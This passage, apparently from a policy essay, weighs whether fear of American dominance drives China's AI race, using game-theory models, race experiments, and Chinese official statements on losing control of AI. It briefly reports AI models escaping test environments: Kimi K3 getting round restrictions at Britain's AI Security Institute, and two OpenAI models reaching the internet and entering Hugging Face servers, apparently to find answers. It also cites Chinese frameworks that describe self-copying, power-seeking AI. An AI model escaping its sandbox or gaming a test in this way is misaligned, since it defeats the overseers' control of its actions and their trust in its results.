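| Both wait | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| Trust threshold | 50% | 13% |

The severity of a catastrophe now matters a great deal, since raising it from 20 to 100 cuts the trust a country needs from 50% to 13%. Tan's result holds for a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but even a modest chance that the rival will wait can make the severity decisive.

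These scores leave out the fear of being dominated. In Tan's equations, a country whose rival deploys a safe AI scores 0, the same as if nobody had deployed anything. So the wish to win drives the race in the model, even though Tan's Lowy article attributes it to fear of defeat and lost sovereignty. If being dominated scores −3 instead, the trust thresholds rise to 86% and 26%, so a worse catastrophe still greatly reduces the trust a country needs.

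The cancellation also requires that a country can't reduce the danger by holding back. In the earlier example for Beijing, the chance of catastrophe was 20% if one side raced and 40% if both did, and catastrophe scored 0. Suppose instead that the chance is 20% in either case. If America races, Beijing then does better by 0.40 if it races too, whether catastrophe scores 0 or −10. With the original chances, racing is better by 0.26 if catastrophe scores 0 but worse by 1.74 if it scores −10. Beijing would hold back even against a racing America if catastrophe scored below −1.3.

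This assumption is easier to accept for the last step of a race than for the years before it. If America is about to switch on a dangerous AI and China goes first, the danger from China's AI replaces the danger from America's. But during development, two hurried projects mean two chances of losing control. Tan's model covers only the last step, so it can't show that fear of catastrophe has no effect on how fast China develops AI before then.

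Abraham and colleagues at RAND found that a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible. Tan disagrees with them less than it seems, because in both models the severity of a catastrophe doesn't change what a country does if its rival is certain to race. Tan studies countries already racing and takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues study countries choosing their pace at the outset, when each may still hold back.

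So the dispute is about whether the United States and China have passed the point at which either could expect the other to wait. Their rapid development of AI doesn't settle this, since a country can race for years and still stop before deploying. Tan partly concedes this when discussing monitoring. A country that can see its rival is far from deploying has time to make its own AI safe, even inside the suicide region. Once both are close to deploying, however, Tan expects monitoring to set off a sprint, because the country that is behind can see that it is about to lose. On this view, greater danger could slow the race for most of its length but not at the end.

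### How many are racing, and what they know

Tan's countries can only deploy or wait, but in an older model competitors also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives each team a random level of skill and lets it choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

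A worse disaster does make these teams more careful. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and skill and safety both range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1. If disaster then becomes bad enough that losing is halfway between disaster and winning, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. How bad a disaster would be affects each team's choice because a team that cuts safety makes its own victory more dangerous.

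The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and on how much they know. At an enmity of 1, it is:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

When teams are fully informed, a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front, while one with a big enough lead can be careful. On average, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit of large leads. Even when enmity is lowered to 0.5, two fully informed teams have a 42% chance of disaster, compared with none if they know nothing. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier to sustain in their model, but they have not worked this out.

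Extra teams can reduce the danger rather than increase it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only unskilled teams then take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Several American companies are racing one another as well as China, so treating the race as a two-player contest may understate the danger. The result about knowledge is harder to apply, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas a government deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether its rival is holding back. But inspectors could hardly check whether a rival is holding back without learning something about its capabilities, and what they learned might be alarming.

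### What people do when they play

People may not behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who acted as companies in online two-player races. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and earned more points. The winner got 100 points but might then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how many of their moves had been unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%.

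Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move, though it should have made them choose it less. Against a rival who always played safe, a player who also did so could expect about 59 points. Always playing unsafe would have earned about 49 points on average with a maximum risk of 60%, and about 12 with a maximum of 90%.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the round before. It nearly doubled the odds when the players were level and the participant had just played safe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after it had failed to support both of their planned hypotheses, so they need testing on new data. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, so Tan's cancellation can't explain why people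 gave it so little attention. Governments would presumably think harder than strangers playing for points, but they too might respond more to a rival's latest move than to an estimate of the danger.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and can do some of their research in secret. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

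In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team that was about to deploy that it could delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. This was probably not because the players knew little about AI, since in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

This is what Tan's model would predict for the end of a race. But players in some games paused before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and those games often turned out better. Agreements to slow down or to develop the AI jointly were rare and fragile. When teams did agree, the facilitator might ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent deployment instead of trying to catch up.

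The games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, used their own judgement to decide what the players' actions achieved, and helped write up the results. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Some of what they found also came from the game's design, in which companies race ahead unless governments act early. And a player who deploys a dangerous AI on the last turn suffers no real harm from it.

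Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and as more consistent. When China won, it had often reduced the danger as far as it could. But most of the games with a location took place in Britain or the United States. The players were predominantly American and European, and the facilitators noticed that many were much less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Their portrayal is therefore better evidence of how Westerners who worry about AI expect Chinese leaders to act than of how those leaders would act.

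## Reading what China's leaders say they fear

In these models, Beijing's choice depends on how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be, how bad they think American dominance would be, and how much they want to win. Nobody outside the leadership can observe these views directly. But Chinese leaders and the institutions under them publish a great deal about AI, and in 2026 some of it became surprisingly blunt about the dangers.

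### Who is speaking

How much a text reveals depends on who wrote it and for which readers.

| Kind of text | What it can show | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's speeches | The line that all other officials must follow | They are general, and some address foreigners |
| Politburo readouts | What the top leaders tell their own officials to work towards | They are edited summaries and hide any disagreement |
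| Ministers' essays | What a ministry worries about, within Xi's line | A minister gains from stressing the threats that the ministry handles |
| Regulators' documents | Which dangers the state wants companies to prepare for | Experts do much of the thinking, and top leaders may pay little attention |
| Party journals | What the Party will print as respectable opinion | Printing a view is less than adopting it |
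| Scholars | Which arguments leaders tolerate and perhaps hear | Scholars don't speak for the leadership |

Repeated warnings about AI are weaker evidence of what China's leaders fear than they seem, because Chinese officials and commentators routinely echo Xi. On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke about the risks of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A week later, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) reproduced that part of the speech almost word for word in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of the Party journal Qiushi. Ten articles that repeat Xi's phrase are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Wording that Xi has not used is stronger evidence, because an author chose it and an editor allowed it.

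Scholars, who have the least authority, use the strongest language. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July 2026 that AI had always carried a risk of human extinction, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, an article on the news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). Zeng and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, have backed a public call to stop developing superintelligence. At an event with US senator Bernie Sanders, which the newsletter Pekingnology transcribed, Zeng explained that nobody has a practical way to keep such a system safe.

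None of this commits the leadership to anything. But in January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between Zeng and one of the paper's own commentators. Chinese leaders therefore tolerate public discussion of the subject and almost certainly know about it.

Different parts of the state also have different concerns. Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes one group of agencies that wants to control information and another that wants AI in use everywhere, quickly. A smaller community worries about the most advanced systems, but Lee thinks it has much less power than either group. Lee also finds little support for restraint in the Chinese military's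 published doctrine. In the same month, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI and avoid an arms race, so quoting only the doctrine or only the diplomat would misrepresent China.

### "Always under human control"

China's regulators were describing loss of control well before Xi raised it in Shanghai. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, stated that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a September 2025 version, which added that such behaviour could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.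 The report also describes an expert commentary on the regulator's website, which explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noticed the change early. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he judged that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities, but that geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress still shaped its thinking about safety.

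By July 2026, Xi himself was voicing the concern. In ChinaTalk's translation, published in *China's Mythos Moment*, he told the Shanghai conference that China must take seriously the "endogenous and derivative risks" of AI, meaning those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was the second of the speech's four points, after openness and innovation.

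Xi returned to the theme at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him saying that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development under human control. The US president, standing next to him, had just written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

These remarks are good evidence that loss of control is now an approved subject of concern at the very top, but weak evidence of how much it frightens Xi. Neither mentions extinction or indicates how likely he thinks a disaster is. A leader who put the chance at 1% could have said the same words as one who put it at 40%, and in the example for Beijing those two leaders would behave very differently.

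### The Qiushi article

Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, went further on 16 November 2026 in an article by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan lists dangers that spread across borders. Criminals fake recordings of politicians and use AI to attack water and electricity systems, and a military algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then warns of something "more alarming" (更令人警惕的是), that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that risks threatening human survival might even appear.

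Qing Yuan states as fact that there are already (已有) signs of escape, but says only that divergent goals may (有可能) emerge and that there may even (甚至可能) be a threat to survival. The passage warns of these last two outcomes without predicting them.

The Chinese for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发, in which 爆发 is also the everyday word for an eruption or an outbreak. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". In English, the term refers specifically to AI improving itself faster and faster. The context favours a meaning close to the English one, because in the paragraph just before the warning, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents show features of continuous self-evolution and that older methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Whichever translation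 is right, goals that diverge from human expectations are what people who worry about loss of control have in mind.

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. That seems right, though the claim is carefully limited. The byline gives Qing Yuan no title or office, and readers could take the warning as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. The sentence was at least not a mistake, since the journal's website ran it again on 27 November in a shorter version of the article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?").

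Qing Yuan's article goes on to praise the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led institution that China launched in Shanghai in 2026. This also gives Qing Yuan a motive to stress risks that no country can solve alone, because such risks are a reason for global governance. But deepfakes and attacks on power stations would have served that purpose, so Qing Yuan didn't need to mention human survival.

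The article includes faster work on trustworthy AI and on identifying risks among its remedies, but it does not call for slowing down. Zhong Yan's commentary in July was more explicit. It said the answer to the danger was "by no means" (决不是) to refuse to develop and use AI, and that governance should speed up while development continued. Neither text offers Chinese restraint. Either a frightened government that expected America to race or one that was only mildly concerned might write this way.

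### Fear of American dominance

The evidence for this fear is older and more plentiful, but it often concerns something slightly different. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* highlights Xi's instruction to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). At a 2018 session, Xi had described AI as a strategic lever for taking the initiative in global technological competition.

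The phrase fits both a wish to win an advantage and a wish to avoid domination. A government afraid of America would want an advantage, and so would one that simply hoped to come first. In the example for Beijing, the trust threshold depended most on how much Beijing valued winning, so it would help a great deal to know which aim Xi had in mind. The wording doesn't settle this, because it mentions neither a rival nor a purpose for the advantage.

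Xi also called at the 2025 session for AI hardware and software that is 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable". "Controllable" here means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply or interfere with it. In the outline of his 2026 Shanghai speech, the same word appears in 安全可控, "safe and controllable", under the heading of risk awareness. A search for statements about "controllable AI" would therefore mix fear of foreign interference with fear of losing control of AI, and would make Chinese concern about rogue systems look older and more widespread than it is.

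At the same session, Xi also said that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges along with unprecedented opportunities. Zhang Xin (张欣) chose to quote this line in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance"), a commentary for the newspaper Global Times. Zhang's list of risks starts with biased algorithms and misuse of data and ends with loss of control. Zhang then accuses some Western countries of using AI to contain the development of others, and says this makes the risks worse.

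Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, writes about the American threat more directly. He runs the civilian intelligence service, which spies abroad and polices political opposition at home. In April 2026 he published an essay in Qiushi that sorts the threats to China into six categories. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists them as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. "Hegemonic" is the usual Chinese word for American behaviour that Beijing dislikes. Chen pointed to the American and Israeli war against Iran, where AI was helping to combine intelligence, recognise targets and conduct operations. He thought this showed "the tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization".

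This is probably the most useful passage in the official texts for judging premise 2. Chen was describing something that had just happened to another government hostile to Washington, and he drew a lesson about AI from it. A Chinese leader who doesn't believe in superintelligence, or who doubts that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage, could still conclude that falling behind America in military AI is dangerous.

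Chen's essay of 13 September 2026, published in a magazine linked to the internet regulator, deals with AI alone and again lists six categories of risk. He warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, but he put political security first. According to Lee's summary, Chen feared that hostile forces would use synthetic recordings and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

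Beijing has feared this kind of interference for years. In October 2023, the Chinese foreign ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) opposed using superiority in AI to manipulate opinion abroad or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. That was more than two years before Amodei wrote that democracies should be able to disrupt autocracies from the inside. So the dominance Chinese officials describe is partly military and economic, but much of it is political. They fear a stronger America would weaken the Party's hold on China.

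### Cheap talk from behind

A sceptic can dismiss China's warnings about losing control of AI as self-serving. Because China is behind, it loses nothing by issuing them. They might persuade the country in the lead to slow down, which would let China catch up, and even if they don't, they make China look responsible.

Events in September 2026 count against the most cynical view, that China's leaders talk about AI danger in order to slow America down. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowing of frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, who rarely agree with him, supported the idea. A government trying to slow America down should have welcomed the proposal. But according to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist for Bloomberg, explains in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*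 (2026) that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

A milder version of the objection still holds. At the White House, Xi could speak up for human control of AI without any risk that Trump would take him up on it. The Qiushi article came out three days before the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen, so it may have been partly for show. China also wants developing countries to join its new organisation, and it gains from looking like the more careful of the two powers.

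The foreign ministry's reaction is also awkward for people who think the fear is sincere. In September the ministry mocked American warnings, and in November the Party's theory journal printed a very similar warning. The two institutions may disagree, or opinion in Beijing may have shifted during the autumn. The simplest explanation is that the ministry objected to the proposed remedy and the people proposing it, and had no settled view of the danger. That would fit a government that takes loss of control seriously but distrusts any American plan for dealing with it.

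Being behind could also weaken the fear. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach that point. If leaders share this view, they can sincerely regard loss of control as a terrible danger and still think it is some way off for China. That should have become harder to believe in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

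Warnings about AI would be better evidence of real fear if China gave something up because of them. They would be hard to dismiss as empty talk if they continued after Chinese models had caught up, or if Beijing limited its own strongest models in response. It would also help to know what officials read in private. One would expect empty talk in foreign-policy speeches, but it is less obvious why regulators would include self-copying, power-seeking AI in a technical framework for Chinese companies if they weren't worried about it. Still, a framework is also just talk until a company has to give something up to comply with it.

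### Whose control?

On another reading, Chinese leaders mainly fear that AI will weaken the Party's control of information and social order, and worry much less about a machine that no one can stop. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

Chen's September essay is the best evidence that China's leaders fear AI mainly as a threat to the Party's control. Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the essay never mentions human extinction. Lee says it calls for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) presents it as a warning about the Party's grip on power. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), the introduction to a French translation of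 the essay, Puel also concludes that the Party worries most about keeping control of politics.

The question is harder to answer because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a phrase such as "AI 安全 risk" can refer to a rogue system, a foreign hacker or a political rumour. The threat to human survival that Qing Yuan describes is literally a "major 安全 risk", the same term that Chen's ministry would use for a subversive video.

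But Chen is a weak guide to the whole leadership on this point. As the minister responsible for political security, he can be expected to put it first, and his April list, which covered every kind of threat, also started with subversion. The regulators' frameworks fit the Party-control reading much less well. An AI that copies itself and gathers resources would be a problem even if it never mentioned politics. In the Chinese version of Xi's formula, as Zhong Yan gives it, the control belongs to 人类, humankind. This doesn't answer Lee's question, because the Party claims to act for the people, but the phrase is an odd choice for someone thinking only of censorship.

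The two worries overlap, because an AI that nobody can control is also one the Party can't control, and a leadership this attached to its own authority might dislike that more than most. But they would lead Beijing to act differently. A Party that feared only for its authority would restrict what AI may say and who may use it, but it would still want the most powerful systems for itself and would have little reason to join in mutual restraint. Rules for powerful models that developers never release would be good evidence that Beijing also fears losing control of AI, because those models can't spread rumours among the public but can still escape from a laboratory.

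China's guidelines for AI agents, which regulators issued in May 2026, are limited evidence that its leaders fear losing control of AI. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. Censorship doesn't explain this, but ordinary product safety might, since customers don't want agents that delete their files.

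### Afraid of both

Many of these texts express fear of both AI catastrophe and Western containment, often a few paragraphs apart. After the warning about human survival, Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" impose export controls, form exclusive clubs and destroy the trust that cooperation requires. Zhang puts loss of control and Western containment side by side. The foreign ministry did something similar in 2023. The simplest explanation is sincere fear of both, although a committee trying to satisfy every ministry would produce similar texts.

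In Zhong Yan's commentary, the two fears become hard to tell apart, because to a reader in Beijing American AI is dangerous whether or not Washington controls it. The commentary concerns an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, were being tested on their hacking skills. They broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers. Zhong Yan calls loss of control a real risk and blames American policy, which leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

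Whether fear would make China race depends partly on whose AI its leaders fear. In David Tan's model of the last step of a race, a country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's gains a reason to deploy first. Chinese leaders could reach that conclusion if they saw loss of control as an American problem, but they would have more reason to hold back if they worried about their own laboratories. Zhong Yan's commentary suggests that they see it as an American problem. The regulators' frameworks and the guidelines for agents suggest worry about Chinese AI, since they apply to Chinese developers, and Qing Yuan writes of "frontier models" without specifying a country.

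### Does any text rank the two fears?

Premise 2 is that Chinese leaders fear American dominance more than catastrophe. None of these texts states which they fear more, and the official formula seems designed to avoid the choice. The 2023 initiative calls for giving development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), and Xi's four points in Shanghai list innovation before risk without stating which should take priority when they conflict.

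The two sources that come closest to ranking these fears disagree. Qing Yuan treats the threat to human survival as more alarming than cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, and mentions American behaviour later, as an obstacle to dealing with such dangers. Chen's April 2026 list of six threats to the country includes coercion by a hegemon and the technology contest, but has no category for an AI that escapes control. However, Qing Yuan was writing about global governance and Chen about national security, so each ranking may reflect the assigned topic more than the leadership's priorities.

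The missing ranking weakens the argument less than it might seem, because in the example for Beijing a government that feared catastrophe more still raced against a racing America. A statement of what China would do if America verifiably held back would be more useful than any ranking. Xi has not made one in these speeches, nor has Chen, and the Party's journals do not contain one. Zhong Yan rules out giving up AI altogether, which hardly anyone has asked China to do. Zeng and Xue want to stop superintelligence and have said so in public, and the Party has neither disowned nor adopted the idea.

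## Checking whether fear of the United States explains what China does

China's official texts do not settle whether fear of the United States would make Beijing race, so China's actions are better evidence. The argument depends on China racing and on fear being the reason, and neither is obvious.

### Whether China is racing

The dispute is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. American labs mostly see AGI as the step before superintelligence. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chan means China's leaders expect AI to transform the economy and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but do not organise their policy around reaching AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White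 House official, agrees that the two countries' goals differ, but thinks the idea of a race is more deeply held in China than in America, where it serves more to justify policies after the fact.

The Politburo's April 2025 study session gives Chan some support. State television's headline about it stressed an "application-oriented approach" (Rinehart 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). China's biggest AI policy of recent years, the August 2025 "AI+" plan, aims to combine AI with manufacturing, science, public services and much else. Matt Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result into a story that ends in AGI, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that ending in mind.

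Rinehart also recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, in the audience at a think-tank event, asked why AI had not destabilised relations more. Krejsa reasoned that anyone in Xi's place who believed the American labs would find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered. One possible answer is that Xi did not believe the labs, which would count against premise 2.

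Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues the opposite. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed an institute for AGI in 2020, several provinces started AGI programmes, and the AI+ plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks widespread adoption brings the money and political support that frontier research needs, so China's enthusiasm for adoption doesn't show a lack of interest in AGI. That seems right, but Johnson also reads AGI ambitions into texts that don't mention AGI. He says Xi's 2018 speech, for example, "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He also quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 national plan, but then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

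The term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". The Politburo first used it in the spring of 2023. A couple of months later the People's Daily explained that it meant AI that can do many tasks instead of one, according to a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about China's race to AGI. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case. The "general-purpose" reading has since become harder to defend, because the Five-Year Plan of 2026 treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab.

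So AGI is now one of the Chinese state's many goals, but a state can have that goal without racing towards it.

### Money, chips and the gap

Chan cites estimates that American technology companies will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027, more than ten times Graylin's annual figure for China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, described a similar imbalance to investors in May 2026, in remarks that leaked in July. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-class chips. Liang said it was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans and had a twentieth of their computing power. Edelman put the American lead at three to 18 months, depending on whom one asks.

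Low spending could mean that China doesn't want to race or that it can't. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued in 2025 that China had added more than a million AI chips the year before but had scattered them across small, underused clusters, because nobody believed in AGI enough to pool them. Liang told investors that only a lack of resources kept DeepSeek from building bigger models. Both could be right, since one company can be short of chips in a country that has plenty. If so, the government could help DeepSeek a great deal by redirecting other companies' chips to it. American export controls limit how many chips China can get but not how it distributes them, so a failure to pool them is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the total is.

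Some state money has reached DeepSeek. In June 2026 the company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出*). The national AI fund invested, as did Tencent and other companies, but Liang personally put in the most, about 20 billion yuan. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). This looks more like a government buying into a successful company than one running a crash programme.

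### Chinese labs on self-improving AI

Chinese lab leaders spoke openly in 2026 about AI that builds better AI, which could turn a lead into what Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told a state-backed technology forum in March that there was already an "actionable path" to models that evolve by themselves.

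Liang described the steps in AI development to the investors, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about for 3 hours and 44 minutes?") by 李 and 温 (2026). Last year's step was reasoning at length before answering, and this year's is agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Next comes learning continuously from experience. After that, Liang expects a model that can do nearly everything people do, including developing its own next version. An investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript to the two reporters, but the company did not reply. In another selection of the remarks, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), published by the Chinese media account "elsewhere", Liang says the next model should be useful to DeepSeek's own developers first and to the public second, because that is the fastest way to AGI.

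In September, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), described a modest working example of AI improving AI systems. An agent running on one of Zhipu's models did most of the work of moving another model to Chinese-made chips. The move took two weeks and made the second model run 3.2 times as fast. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026) reports Tang's view that models have begun to improve the systems that serve them, though full self-improvement is still far off. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it created new risks for human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans", published by researchers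 from leading Chinese universities and technology companies.

Qian thinks Chinese scientists mostly expect a slower route than Americans do, in which AI reaches human level by interacting with the physical world. That route would suit China, which has many robots and few advanced chips. Liang is an important exception, because in his sequence robots come last, after AI has learned to improve itself.

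This evidence strongly suggests that Chinese labs care about more than applications, but their leaders don't sound afraid of America. Liang talks about goodwill towards the world and about shrinking the American lead to six months or even three, and adds that DeepSeek's staff rarely work overtime. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may not expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

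Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, told Thompson that these companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American labs to do the hard work on alignment and security, which they can then borrow. This plan is reckless if the Americans haven't solved those problems by the time the Chinese labs catch up. But a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's progress, so an American slowdown would probably slow the Chinese labs somewhat too, whatever Beijing wanted.

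### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

If fear of America drives Chinese policy, that policy should change after American advances in ways China had not already planned. The usual first example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's London lab DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. That July, China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who formerly ran Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

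The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy listed AI among its eleven priority areas in July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol lost. Ke Jie's defeat came only two months before the national plan, too late to have prompted it. Lee's defeat may well have made officials more ambitious. But losing at a game that China invented is more humiliating than threatening, so wounded pride explains the reaction at least as well as fear of domination does.

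The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, but it also called AI a new engine of growth and set a target of more than a trillion yuan for the core industry by 2030. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about backward technology and the survival of the regime help this message catch on. If Zeng is right, some of the talk of threats is meant to get provincial officials to spend money, and may not be the leadership's reason for wanting AI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes later research spread across some 30 organisations in fields the plan named, such as brain-inspired AI, which China regards as leading towards general AI.

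### The chip controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The restrictions and Sullivan's statement were much closer to what the argument says Beijing fears than a game of Go was.

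Chan says China has responded by trying to reproduce almost the whole semiconductor supply chain at home, which probably no country has ever done. The chain now stretches across the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Chinese companies are also linking large numbers of weaker chips together and designing models that need less computing power. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese labs in the short run.

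But Beijing already wanted self-reliance before the American export controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Xi was calling for control of key technologies in 2018. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to share that goal, because a company that can buy the best American chips has little reason to use worse Chinese ones. Edelman concludes that we may never know whether Xi would have had enough support at home for such a costly effort if Washington had not acted.

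Beijing clearly fears depending on America, as this shows, and the controls made that fear worse. It doesn't follow that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, because a country that has lost its supplier will look for another whether it fears conquest or just wants to keep its factories running.

### ChatGPT and the measures that followed

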